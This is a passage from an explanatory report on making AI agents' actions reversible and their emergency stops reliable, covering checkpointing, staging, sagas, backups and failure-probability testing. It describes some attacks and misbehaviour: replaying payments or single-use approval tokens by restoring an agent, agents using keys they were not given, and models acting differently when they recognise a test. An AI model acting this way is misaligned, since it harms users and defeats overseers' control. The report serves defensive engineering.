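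The definitions are part of the problem. Under them, a message to an outsider is R4 if sending it is the purpose of the call, but notifications that a service sends as a side effect don't count. Moving a calendar entry could therefore be R1 even if it emails every guest, while a reviewer who counts the emails would choose R4. Sufi also sometimes made different assumptions about who could carry out a recovery.

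The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, which shows that the code follows the rules on those inputs. But the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks can't reveal cases where the rules assign the wrong class. An owner could still use the five classes to ask good questions about a tool. Before relying on R1 for a particular action, the owner should try the undo on test data, including a case in which somebody else makes a change between the action and the undo.

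### POLAR: finding the way back first

Classifying each tool in advance by whether its actions can be undone takes little account of the current situation. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a way to undo each proposed action before allowing it. The software uses the current state of the data and a hand-written list of which actions reverse or compensate for others. When an airline's AI agent proposes changing a flight, for example, the software looks for a permitted sequence of steps that would change it back.

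POLAR scores each step in that sequence from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the list writer's confidence in the entry. An action that can reverse itself only under a stated condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the estimated loss, such as a cancellation fee. Actions that consume something irreplaceable or send something to an outsider score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. For example, with a confidence of 0.95, an action with an estimated loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76 and is blocked.

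POLAR doesn't call a language model to make this decision, so an attacker can't use prompt injection to get an action approved. It also doesn't test the inverse steps by running them. If the list omits an irreversible effect, POLAR can approve an action that nobody can undo.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models, most of them small. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and type of work. The clearest gains were in airline tasks, where four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In shop tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked the model's attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, because the list classed both as actions that affect outsiders. Customers often have legitimate return requests, which a useful shop assistant must be able to process.

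Even the airline gains may have little to do with the ability to undo actions. When Kang and colleagues removed nearly all the usable inverses from the list, so that POLAR blocked almost every change, one model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full list. Weak agents may score better because the software stops them from making changes. The scores also measure completed tasks, and nobody assessed whether the 1,745 blocked actions would have done harm.

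POLAR's search could still help decide when to ask a person. It can show the owner the proposed way to undo the action, or the step that can't be undone, which is more informative than "R4" alone. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks for consent, but their surviving records were too inconsistent to show whether it worked better than blocking.

### Reversible actions can still do harm

Waghmare and Sufi warn that a compensable action can seriously affect people before anyone compensates them. If the assistant wrongly charges a customer €2,000 and refunds it four days later, the customer may already have missed a rent payment. Restorable actions carry the same risk. The owner can move an archived complaint back to the inbox with one click, but if it sat in the archive for three weeks, the customer may have switched to another company.

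Harm can also come from a combination of actions that each worked as intended. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has paid for a trip that won't take place. The agent would have avoided the loss by checking both prices before booking anything.

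An R0 action changes nothing outside the agent, but it can still enable a harmful one. For example, searching a mailbox puts private messages into the agent's context, and another tool may then send them out. Model Context Protocol points out that the risk of an email search depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

Conversely, many irreversible actions are harmless. Every email to a customer is R4, including a one-line confirmation that an order has arrived. The owner could let the assistant send these confirmations without approval if they use a fixed template and go to existing customers. The owner could still require approval before the assistant changes the payment terms on every customer's account, even if the old terms can be restored from a saved copy.

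## How changes are rolled back

Suppose a customer returns an €80 lamp from order 2207, and the owner asks the office assistant to refund it. The assistant mistakenly processes order 2270, which belongs to another customer. It marks that order as refunded in a spreadsheet the whole staff shares, issues the refund through the billing service and emails that customer to confirm it.

The owner now has to undo an edit, a payment and an email. Software can restore the earlier state from a saved copy, hold changes back until they pass a check, or take further actions that offset them. How well each method works depends on which of the three changes it is used for.

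### Restoring from a saved copy

Many services save a copy automatically. An online spreadsheet usually has a version history. A trash folder or a delayed deletion like Railway's keeps the original for a fixed period. But restoring a whole file to an earlier version can erase a colleague's later work.

An agent that runs commands on a computer changes documents, installs software and starts programs that hold data in memory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) centers on the problem that files and running programs depend on each other. Restoring only the files leaves programs holding the contents of files that no longer exist, while programs restored on their own resume with files that have since changed.

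Saving everything at each step is slow. Dong and colleagues found that E2B, an existing sandbox for agents, took 1,072 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 425 milliseconds to restore one on coding tasks. A simpler method, which copied the files back and then repeated the agent's earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds per restoration. Copying the files took only 4% of that time, and restarting the agent and repeating its actions took the rest.

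DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In the tasks that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed 12.2% of the programs' memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox stores files in layers. To save a checkpoint, it makes the top layer read-only and adds an empty layer above it for later edits. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program. To roll back, it switches to the earlier set of layers and then starts a new program from the frozen copy. This order ensures that the program never runs with the wrong files.

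DeltaBox saves a checkpoint in 10.83 milliseconds while the agent is waiting for the model's reply, so saving doesn't delay the agent. Rolling back takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the frozen copy is no longer in memory. Saving and restoring took up 1 to 2% of the total running time with DeltaBox, compared with 39 to 51% with the systems that Dong and colleagues compared it to.

These savings matter most for the work Dong and colleagues tested, in which a coding agent tries many solutions and constantly backtracks. An owner who rolls back once a month won't notice whether it takes two milliseconds or a second. Low-overhead checkpoints are more useful to that owner, because a harness can then save before every action instead of once at the start of the day.

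### An agent that goes back to an earlier checkpoint

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether returning to an earlier state helps an agent finish its task. Their software saves the agent's context and the files in its working folder before the model chooses each action. An agent that considers itself stuck can request a list of checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The software then ends the run, restores the context and files from that checkpoint, and adds the note to the context. It takes the results of earlier tool calls from a log, so it doesn't repeat them.

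The researchers used 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. After a failed submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed. A run ended when the agent succeeded or when it failed the same requirement five times in a row. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share of tasks completed depended heavily on what the software restored:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
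| Start again with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than not rolling back. The agent resumed with a context that described the folder's earlier state, while the folder still contained changes from the abandoned attempt.

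Returning to a checkpoint partway through a task can work better than starting again. In one task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately malformed ones that it had to leave unchanged. A wrong setting made its script overwrite those six with valid images. An agent that carried on created new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started again recovered the originals but lost its repairs each time, and none of its 26 new attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point before it ran the script, kept the repairs and finished the task.

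Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and gave two agents identical copies of each. The agent that could go back completed 30% of them, compared with 8% for the agent that could only continue. The researchers set no limit on time or tokens and don't report how much AgentRewind adds to either.

Software checked every submission in these tests, so the agents also had a reliable signal that something was wrong. The office assistant has no such signal. After refunding the wrong customer, it would have no reason to go back, so the owner would have to notice the mistake.

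AgentRewind restores only the working folder, and not everything in it. For example, it doesn't restore most file permissions or any Git history stored at the folder's top level. It also can't undo network requests or changes at outside services. In the refund task, the spreadsheet's own version history could restore the status of order 2270, but no checkpoint could recover the €80 or unsend the email.

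### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint erases its record of any payments it made after that point, so it may make them again. Payment services try to prevent accidental repeats by using a unique identifier for each request. When a service receives the same identifier twice, it returns the first result instead of paying again.

A service can recognize a retry from an ordinary program because the program sends exactly the same request again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a language model writes the request from scratch each time. In their example, an agent sends Bob $500 and then crashes. The framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer, the model generates a new identifier, and the bank treats the request as a new payment. Bob ends up with $1,000, and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

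Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate identifiers. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restoration and in none of the ten without one. Ten runs with one model can't establish how often this happens elsewhere, but the cause is general, because any identifier that exists only in the agent's context is lost when someone restores an earlier context.

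An attacker can exploit this to collect repeated payments. If Bob runs a service that the agent uses to confirm receipts, he can make the service return a malformed reply that crashes the agent after each payment. Each time the framework restores the agent, the agent pays Bob again.

Restoring an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. Suppose a manager issues a single-use token to approve deleting one customer's data, and the agent deletes the data. A dishonest employee could restore the agent to the moment after the approval, when it still held the token, and tell it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both of Zheng and colleagues' attempts when the service checked only the token's digital signature, but failed every time when the service kept a list of used tokens.

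Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks and products and found reports of repeated or leftover effects from tool calls for all of them. In CrewAI, for example, an agent team ran twice and sent its emails both times. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

### A log of outside effects

The remedy is to record outside effects in a log that a rollback doesn't change. In the refund task, the gateway could keep this log. Before forwarding the assistant's refund request, the gateway creates an identifier and records the order, the amount and that the request is about to be sent. It then sends the request and logs the result. If someone restores the assistant and it requests the refund again, the gateway finds the entry and returns the recorded result without contacting the billing service.

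The gateway must write the log entry before sending the request, since a crash could otherwise leave a refund with no trace in the log. If a crash comes after the gateway sends the request but before it records the result, the log contains an identifier with no outcome. The gateway can then safely resend the request with the same identifier if the billing service recognises repeats. Otherwise, it has to look up whether the refund exists or ask the owner.

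It can be hard to tell whether two requests are the same. A customer who returns two €80 lamps from one order is entitled to two refunds, but a gateway that compares only the order and the amount would block the second. Zheng and colleagues propose having a language model compare the new request with the log by purpose, ignoring details such as timestamps. If the purpose is the same, the software returns the old result. If the recipient differs, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new line of work.

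Zheng and colleagues did not build this system, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request or be manipulated by an attack. If the firm already numbers its returns, a fixed rule of one refund per return number is more dependable. The number must come from the firm's records, because a restored assistant could generate a new one. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) places a related safeguard in the component that saves and loads checkpoints, so a framework can apply it whenever an agent resumes.

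### Staging changes in a copy and an outbox

Staging can prevent mistakes such as refunding the wrong customer by delaying an agent's effects. The agent edits a copy of the files, while its messages and payments wait in a list called an outbox. When the task is complete, software checks all the changes together and either releases or discards them. YoloFS, a file system that lets users review an agent's changes, stages file changes but has no outbox.

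Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that stages both. They follow an agent that investigates a service outage with four tool calls:

1. The agent reads the application's logs, which happen to contain a secret key. Cordon lets it read them and gives the result a label, so that it can track where the information goes.
2. The agent runs a command to summarise the failures. Cordon runs the command in a temporary copy of the working folder, with network access blocked by default, and records that the summary came from the logs.
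3. The agent writes a note about how to fix the problem. The note goes into the copy, where the agent can read it but nobody else can.
4. The agent sends a message to the staff on call through Slack, a workplace chat service. Cordon puts the message in the outbox and records that its text came from the summary.

Each call is reasonable by itself, but together they carry information from a file containing a secret to a chat channel. A filter that looks for the exact key could miss the leak if the summary had reworded or encoded the key. Cordon checks the whole chain of calls and, if the channel is not authorized to receive information derived from the secret, discards the note and cancels the message.

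If the check succeeds, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to release, then moves the files into the real folder and sends the message. After a crash partway through, it uses the list to finish moving the files or to put the old ones back. Cordon, not the model, keeps an identifier for each message. It won't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

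Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which the agent caused harm when it had no protection. Cordon prevented the harm in all 45. Defences modelled on existing approaches, such as output filters and checks on individual tool calls, prevented it in 14 and detected it only afterwards in another five. However, the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for and wrote their own versions of the rival defences. The result is therefore good evidence that Cordon handles the cases it was made for, but much weaker evidence that it handles unfamiliar ones.

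Staging didn't stop the agent from completing harmless work. On samples from two standard benchmarks, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90% with it on τ-bench, and 100% with or without it on Terminal-Bench.

In a separate test of rollback, Chen and colleagues damaged a working folder in five ways, undid the damage and checked whether work could continue. Over 15 trials, Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could continue every time. Git's ordinary restore command was only slightly slower, but work couldn't continue in any of its trials. It left a median of 73 differences, mostly because it ignores files that Git doesn't track. A more thorough combination of Git commands succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and failed when the agent had changed file permissions.

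The main drawback is waiting for people to approve requests. On the 45 risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the reviewer approved every request, with an average of one approval per task. Ordinary work should need fewer approvals, but an owner who has to approve every email would soon stop reading them.

### Where staging fails

Staging works only for actions that pass through it. If a plugin contacts an outside service directly, Cordon can't hold the effect back. It either blocks such a tool or records that it can't undo what the tool did.

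An agent also can't see the result of an action that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the confirmation email should include the refund number that the billing service issues. That number doesn't exist while the refund is waiting in the outbox. The gateway could release the refund first and add the number before it sends the email, but then the refund is final while the rest of the task is still waiting.

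The copy can also go out of date if a colleague edits the shared spreadsheet while the assistant's version is waiting for approval. The gateway should therefore stage just the one-cell change and apply it only if the cell still has its old value.

Even after approval, the changes don't take effect together, because the spreadsheet, the billing service and the mail service are separate systems. The gateway should issue the refund first, since the billing service may reject it, then update the sheet and then send the email. If the refund fails, the customer has not received a false confirmation and the sheet is still correct.

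Checking smaller parts of a task shortens the wait. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) divides data analysis into short cycles in which an agent explores the data, runs code and checks the result. Failed attempts don't reach the agent's memory or its saved work. But a check on one cycle can miss a harm that arises only from several cycles together, like the leaked key in Cordon's example. The check also relies partly on the model's confidence in its own output, which may be high even when the model is wrong.

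No form of staging helps if the check can't recognise the mistake. In the refund task, a rule that compares the refund with the price of the order would miss the mistake if order 2270 was also for an €80 lamp. The check has to compare the order number with the firm's record of the returned lamp.

### Compensation by sagas

Some actions can't wait for the rest of the task. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for database jobs that ran so long that locking the data would have held up everyone else. They called such a job a saga. The programmer splits it into smaller steps, T₁ to Tₙ, which take effect one after another. For each step Tᵢ, the programmer also writes a compensating step Cᵢ. If the job fails after T₁ to Tⱼ have finished, the software runs

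Cⱼ, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁.

An agent should undo its changes in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that created a customer account and then added a subscription should cancel the subscription before closing the account.

A saga needs a log of finished steps with the details each compensation requires, such as the refund number. It doesn't need a copy of the whole system. In the lamp example, T₁ edits the spreadsheet, T₂ issues the refund and T₃ sends the email. Suppose the assistant has the right customer this time, but the mail service rejects the email. The software would run C₂ to cancel the refund and then C₁ to restore the old status in the spreadsheet.

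Running the compensations would be a poor response to a ten-minute mail outage, because the customer is owed the refund. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allow for forward recovery, in which the software continues from a saved point and completes the job. The software should retry the email and run the compensations only if the task itself was wrong.

When the assistant refunds the wrong customer, all three steps succeed, so nothing triggers the saga's compensations. Once the owner notices and starts them, C₃ sends a correction, C₂ tries to recover the money and C₁ corrects the spreadsheet. If the refund is still pending, the billing service may be able to cancel it. Otherwise, the owner has to ask the customer to pay back the €80, probably in the same email as the correction, and the customer may refuse.

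A compensation can also fail. If the billing service is unavailable when C₂ runs, the software has to keep retrying with the same identifier so that it doesn't compensate twice. If C₂ keeps failing, the software should leave the task open for a person and not report it as undone. Running C₁ also doesn't reopen a complaint that a colleague closed after seeing "refunded" next to order 2270.

### SagaLLM and STRATUS

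Two systems have adapted this pattern for language model agents. SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng (2025), coordinates several agents on a shared plan. According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it draws up the plan and runs them in reverse order after a failure. It also saves checkpoints, and separate agents validate the work.

Preparing compensations in advance lets people read them before anything goes wrong. But a language model writes them, so if it misunderstands the task, the compensation can be wrong too. For example, a model that confuses orders 2207 and 2270 may write a compensation for the wrong one. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note that the approach also assumes that a compensation exists and that someone can reconstruct the original state, and that neither is true for many outside effects.

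Kang and colleagues tested a simplified system based on SagaLLM's pattern alongside their own POLAR software. The simplified system's average score was higher than that of agents with no safeguard in 7 of 18 combinations of model and type of customer service, and lower in 11. Four of the seven improvements were in airline tasks. They caution that their version is not a faithful reproduction, so these scores are weak evidence about SagaLLM itself.

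STRATUS repairs faults in cloud computing systems, where an attempted repair can make an outage worse. According to Kang and colleagues, it divides the work into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions so it can reverse the most recent one first. After each transaction, STRATUS rates the severity of the system's problems as a single number and uses it to decide whether to keep or undo the changes.

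This rule suits cloud systems because software can measure failed requests and crashed programs within minutes. The refund task has no comparable measure of failure. After a wrong refund, the spreadsheet, billing and mail services still work normally, so the first sign of trouble may be a complaint from the customer who is still waiting for €80.

### What each method can reverse in the refund task

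The methods give different results for each of the assistant's three changes:

| Change | Restoration | Staging, before release | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in the shared spreadsheet | Exact, from version history, if nobody has edited the sheet since | Discard the edit; colleagues never see it | Write the old status back; colleagues may have acted on the wrong one |
| €80 refund | Not possible; a checkpoint only removes the assistant's record of it | Cancel it; no money has moved | Cancel it if it is still pending; otherwise ask for the money back |
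| Email to the customer | Not possible; deleting the copy in the sent folder doesn't recall it | Delete it; the customer receives nothing | Send a correction, which the customer may not read |

A sensible arrangement combines these methods. The assistant can edit the spreadsheet directly, because version history is enough to undo a mistake. The refund and the email should wait in an outbox until the order number passes a check against the firm's record of returns. The owner should also have a compensating action ready for each, in case the check misses something. Holding every refund in the outbox for an hour would also help, because few customers mind the delay and the owner can cancel a mistaken refund without having to ask for the money back.

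### Backups beyond the agent's reach

Each of these methods relies on something saved beforehand, such as a file version or a log. An agent that can delete both the data and the saved copy can turn a recoverable mistake into a permanent one. It can do this unintentionally, as the damaged Git history in the Claude Code incident shows.

AgentRewind keeps its saved versions outside the working folder, so a command that empties the folder leaves them intact. But a mistaken command could still delete them if the agent's account can write to that location. Cordon gives stronger protection by letting the commands it runs write only to the temporary copy, so they can't change the real files or the saved versions.

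For the office, a separate backup program should fetch the data under its own account. Neither the assistant nor the computer it runs on should have a credential for the backup storage, since agents sometimes find and use keys they were not given. The storage service should also block every account, including the one that made the copy, from deleting or overwriting it before a set date. Otherwise, one stolen or misplaced credential could be used to remove every copy.

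The owner has to keep copies for longer than it takes to notice a mistake. Suppose the firm makes a backup every night and keeps the last seven. If the assistant corrupts the customer list and nobody notices for ten days, all seven copies contain the corrupted list. Also keeping one copy from each of the past 12 months would preserve an uncorrupted list at little cost, although restoring a monthly copy could lose several weeks of later changes.

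The assistant should not be able to edit the log of outside effects, because it might remove the entry for a refund and then issue the refund again. The log should also be on a different system from the data being rolled back. Otherwise, if the owner restores an entire server from last night's backup, today's refunds disappear from the log, and a restarted assistant could repeat them.

Restoring a backup can bring back old permissions too. Zheng and colleagues cite a report about Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot. Before restarting an agent, the owner should disable any credentials that the backup restored and compare the log with the billing service's own list of refunds.

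### How few systems offer rollback

Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, most of them published between 2023 and mid-2026. Of these, 269 addressed retrieving stored information and 200 addressed writing it, but only 27, about 6%, offered any form of rollback. The share offering rollback rose from zero among works from before 2025 to 9.5% among those from 2026.

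The 27 works cover different kinds of rollback. Some can only revert a fact in the agent's memory, some can compensate for a half-finished task, and some deal with effects outside the agent, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues did not count these separately, but they report that the last kind is rarer than the total suggests. An owner who reads that a product "supports rollback" should therefore ask which kinds it supports.

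The figure of 27 is also uncertain. Two people independently labelled a sample and agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The share among actual systems is probably higher than 6%, because the 435 works include surveys, benchmarks and older papers on human memory, which could hardly offer rollback. But Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback and related controls, which should have raised the count. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be far below the number for retrieval.

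Ding and colleagues found no work that measured how often agents recovered from corrupted stored information or what resources recovery took. Chen and colleagues' rollback trials and Zhuang and colleagues' 50 failed runs provide some figures for files and unfinished tasks, but neither group measured how much of a mistaken payment was recovered.

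## Measuring and testing whether a stop works

A stop can break without anyone noticing, because the agent still works normally. If the login that the office assistant's stop button uses expired in March, the owner might not find out until September, when the assistant is deleting the wrong mail. Backups have the same weakness, and the backup for *The Challenge Sverige* failed when its makers needed it.

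### Faults that stay hidden

Engineers face this problem with equipment such as the shutdown valve on a storage tank, which may sit unused for years. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics, separates dangerous faults that the system detects itself from those it doesn't. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that a detected fault usually leaves people unprotected only for the few hours a repair takes. A hidden fault can last until the next emergency unless engineers first find it with a proof test, a scheduled test that triggers the safety function to check whether it still works.

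The standard measures rarely needed functions by their average probability of failure on demand, the chance that a function fails if someone needs it at a random moment. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the standard's four safety integrity levels. Level 1 allows a probability between 1% and 10%, level 2 between 0.1% and 1%, and each further level is ten times stricter. The level a function needs depends on the consequences of a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a level also determines how rigorous the development has to be, so a function can't qualify for a level on test results alone.

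ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related controls of machines, measures reliability by the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which suits a guard that workers open many times a day. It also considers diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. An owner who pauses an AI assistant every day would soon notice a broken pause button. The emergency stop is rarely used, so it needs automatic checks, for example that its login is still valid, and proof tests for the faults those checks miss.

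### How often to test

Suppose hidden dangerous faults arise at a rate *λ*, and *T* is the time between proof tests. Shortly after a test, the stop almost certainly works. The probability that it has broken then grows to about *λT* just before the next test, so the average is about

*λT*/2.

If *λ* is 0.1 a year, or one hidden fault every ten years on average, a stop that is tested yearly has a 5% probability of failing when the owner needs it. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%. The rate of 0.1 is only an illustration, and an owner would have to estimate the actual rate from records of past faults.

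The formula also assumes that each test reveals every hidden fault. The 61508 Association gives the example of a valve test in which engineers inspect the valve and time its closing, but don't check for internal leaks. Leaks account for 15% of failures in the data the association uses, so the test covers only 85%. Similarly, a test that checks only whether the assistant's loop has ended would miss a script that is still deleting files.

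If a test reveals a share *c* of the hidden faults, and the rest last until a thorough inspection after time *L*, the formula in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives

*cλT*/2 + (1 − *c*)*λL*/2.

With monthly tests that cover 85% of faults and a thorough inspection once a year, the probability of failure is about 1.1%. The faults that the monthly tests miss account for two-thirds of this. Testing daily instead would lower the total only to about 0.8%, while monthly tests that caught every fault would lower it to about 0.4%. Adding a check for running scripts may therefore help more than testing more often.

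If a test reveals a fault and the firm keeps using the assistant during a month-long repair of the stop, this adds *λ* times the repair time, or about 0.8%, to the probability that the stop fails when needed. That is twice the probability from hidden faults under complete monthly tests. The owner can avoid this added risk by leaving the assistant switched off until the stop works again.

### Adding a second stop channel

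Suppose the owner can stop the deletions either by pressing a stop button that ends the loop or by disabling the assistant's login at the mail service. If the two channels fail independently, the probability that both are broken averages (*λT*)²/3, or 0.33% with yearly tests. This is higher than the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the channels' average probabilities of 5% each, because the two probabilities peak together, just before the next test.

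However, one event can disable both channels, which engineers call a common-cause failure. They usually describe it with the beta factor *β*, the share of each channel's fault rate that comes from such events. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes this as still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508. The probability of failure becomes

((1 − *β*)*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2.

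With yearly tests and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.27% and the second, which covers shared causes, is 0.5%, for a total of about 0.8%. The 61508 Association's worked example uses a *β* of 0.1 for valves and 0.02 for some electronic parts. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which covers digital controls in nuclear plants, includes a scoring method that can give a *β* as high as 0.3.

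| Stop channels | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 0.42% |
| Two, no shared causes | 0.33% | 0.002% |
| Two, *β* = 0.1 | 0.77% | 0.04% |
| Two, *β* = 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.13% |

An agent's stop channels can easily fail for the same reason. A stop button in a chat app and a typed stop command both fail if the chat service is down. The button and the mail service's settings page may both need the office network. They may also use the same identity provider, the service that checks logins, so an outage of that service would lock the owner out of both. A faulty update to the harness could break every stop inside it.

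Removing a shared cause can reduce the probability of failure about as much as adding another channel. With yearly tests, a third channel with the same *β* of 0.1 would lower the probability from 0.77% to 0.52%, while halving *β* instead would lower it to 0.55%. When Yue's stop messages failed, ending the process at the Mac mini worked because it didn't depend on the phone or the chat.

Machine builders handle one shared cause, a lost connection, by making it trigger the stop. According to *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), European rules require a machine with a wireless control to stop automatically when it loses the control signal. A harness could likewise end its loop if it can't reach the stop server for 30 seconds. A network failure would then interrupt the assistant's work, but it couldn't leave the assistant running beyond the stop server's reach.

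### Where the formulas fail for agents

These formulas assume that faults arise at a constant rate and that a successful test leaves the stop as good as new. ISO's 2026 supplement on calculating failure rates for machine controls also assumes constant rates. But if the firm updates the harness every week, updates will introduce many of the faults, and a test of one version doesn't cover the next. The owner should therefore have the stop tested before each update goes live, as well as on a schedule.

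Some software faults behave like a broken part. If the program that listens for stop orders crashes, it stays down until someone notices and restarts it, so *λT*/2 is a reasonable estimate. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that a design error, by contrast, is present from the start and causes a failure only under certain conditions. Suppose the harness can't interrupt file conversions, which take 3% of the assistant's working time. A stop at a random moment during work then fails 3% of the time, whether the owner tests it monthly or daily, until somebody finds and fixes the error.

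Safety engineers don't normally assign software a random failure rate. They measure random failures in hardware but rely on increasingly rigorous development methods for software, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026).

Joshi found two faults in one harness. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported aborting it, but the command ran to the end in all three trials. Anyone who checked the command's effects would find this fault on the first try. Another stop test failed once in ten runs, and Joshi found no cause. A single yearly test can easily miss a fault like that.

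A model may also respond differently when it recognises a test. If a stop relies on the model obeying it, a good result in an obviously fake mailbox may not carry over to a real one. A stop enforced by ordinary software avoids most of this problem, although the model still determines which calls are under way when the stop order arrives. Khan leaves open whether models that notice an approval gate change how they group their calls.

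The formulas treat the need for a stop and the stop's failure as unrelated. An attacker who takes over the assistant might disable its stop first, so the stop would be most likely to fail when the owner needs it.

### A stop-and-restore drill for the inbox assistant

The owner can test more of the system by letting the assistant do real work on a test mailbox and then stopping it. The test copy should use the same harness and model versions, kinds of permission and mail provider as the real assistant. The mailbox could contain 2,000 invented messages with ordinary names and subjects, so that the model has few cues that it is being tested. Before the drill, a separate program records the contents of every message and lists all filters, scheduled jobs and credentials, and the normal backup runs.

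The assistant then clears out newsletters with the help of two sub-agents, creates a mail filter, and schedules another clean-up for half an hour later. At a random moment, the owner stops it from a phone. The separate program watches the mailbox for at least an hour, or longer if any credential could remain valid beyond that. In another run, nobody orders a stop, to confirm that the assistant would have continued. Without this check, an assistant that had already finished its work could pass the drill.

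The results might look like this:

| Measure | How to measure it | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop latency | Time from the order to the last effect in the mail service's log | The loop ends after 4 seconds and the last sub-agent after 11, but the filter deletes a message after 7 minutes, so the latency is 7 minutes |
| Actions after the order | Changes in the same log after the order | 9 deletions |
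| Surviving credentials | Try a small change with each one, at once and again after an hour | 1 of 4 still works after an hour |
| State left behind | Compare messages, filters and schedules with the conditions for a safe state | The scheduled clean-up is gone, but the filter is still active |
| Share of data restored | Restore the deleted messages and compare them with the recorded contents | 291 of 300, or 97% |

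The measurements should come from the mail service, because the harness may report a stop too early. Khan recorded each effect at the point where the tool could no longer take it back. This is the right point to measure because a deletion the harness has requested may still be preventable until the mail service carries it out. The program should record the stop order and the deletions against the same clock, since the clocks on the owner's phone and the mail service may differ slightly.

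The share of data restored should be measured against the deleted messages rather than the whole mailbox. In the example, the mailbox as a whole is 99.6% complete even though nine of the 300 deleted messages are lost. Those nine might have arrived after the last backup, in which case the remedy is more frequent backups. The owner should also record how long the restoration takes, because a firm may be unable to work if its mail is missing for two days.

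Each stop channel needs its own test with the other switched off. If the stop button ends the agent's loop and disables its login together, the test can succeed even when one of them is broken, and the owner would wrongly believe that both work. Another test should cut off the office network or the identity provider to check whether any channel still works without it.

The timing of the stop order also matters. Joshi recommends stopping the agent in different phases, such as before it sends a request to the model, while a reply is arriving, during a tool call and while it waits to retry. Joshi also repeats tests of the phases most prone to timing faults 30 times. Software can run these repeated tests before each update, and the owner can do the full phone drill less often.

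### What 120 successes establish

If a stop fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with an unbroken run at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When a stop succeeds in all 120 of 120 trials, as in Munirathinam's run with the interceptor, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 2.5%. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials alone can't establish that. A two-sided 95% interval, which Munirathinam uses for other results, would extend to 3.0%. A single failure in 120 trials would raise the one-sided limit to about 3.9%.

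Twelve successful monthly drills are still compatible with a failure rate of 22%. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 1%, the owner would need 299 successes without a failure, and to bring it below 0.1%, 2,995. That is too many to do by hand on a phone, so demonstrating a low failure rate requires automated trials. Even automated trials can miss rare faults. Khan calculates that a fault that occurs 3% of the time has about a 4.8% chance of not appearing in 100 trials.

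The calculation also requires trials that resemble real emergencies. If all 120 trials interrupt the assistant between two short tool calls, they provide no evidence about a stop during a long script. If they all use one version of the harness, the results may not apply to the next. An owner would learn more from 120 trials spread over different phases, tools and numbers of sub-agents, provided the mix reflects how the assistant works.

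### What the ROGUE-AI replications found

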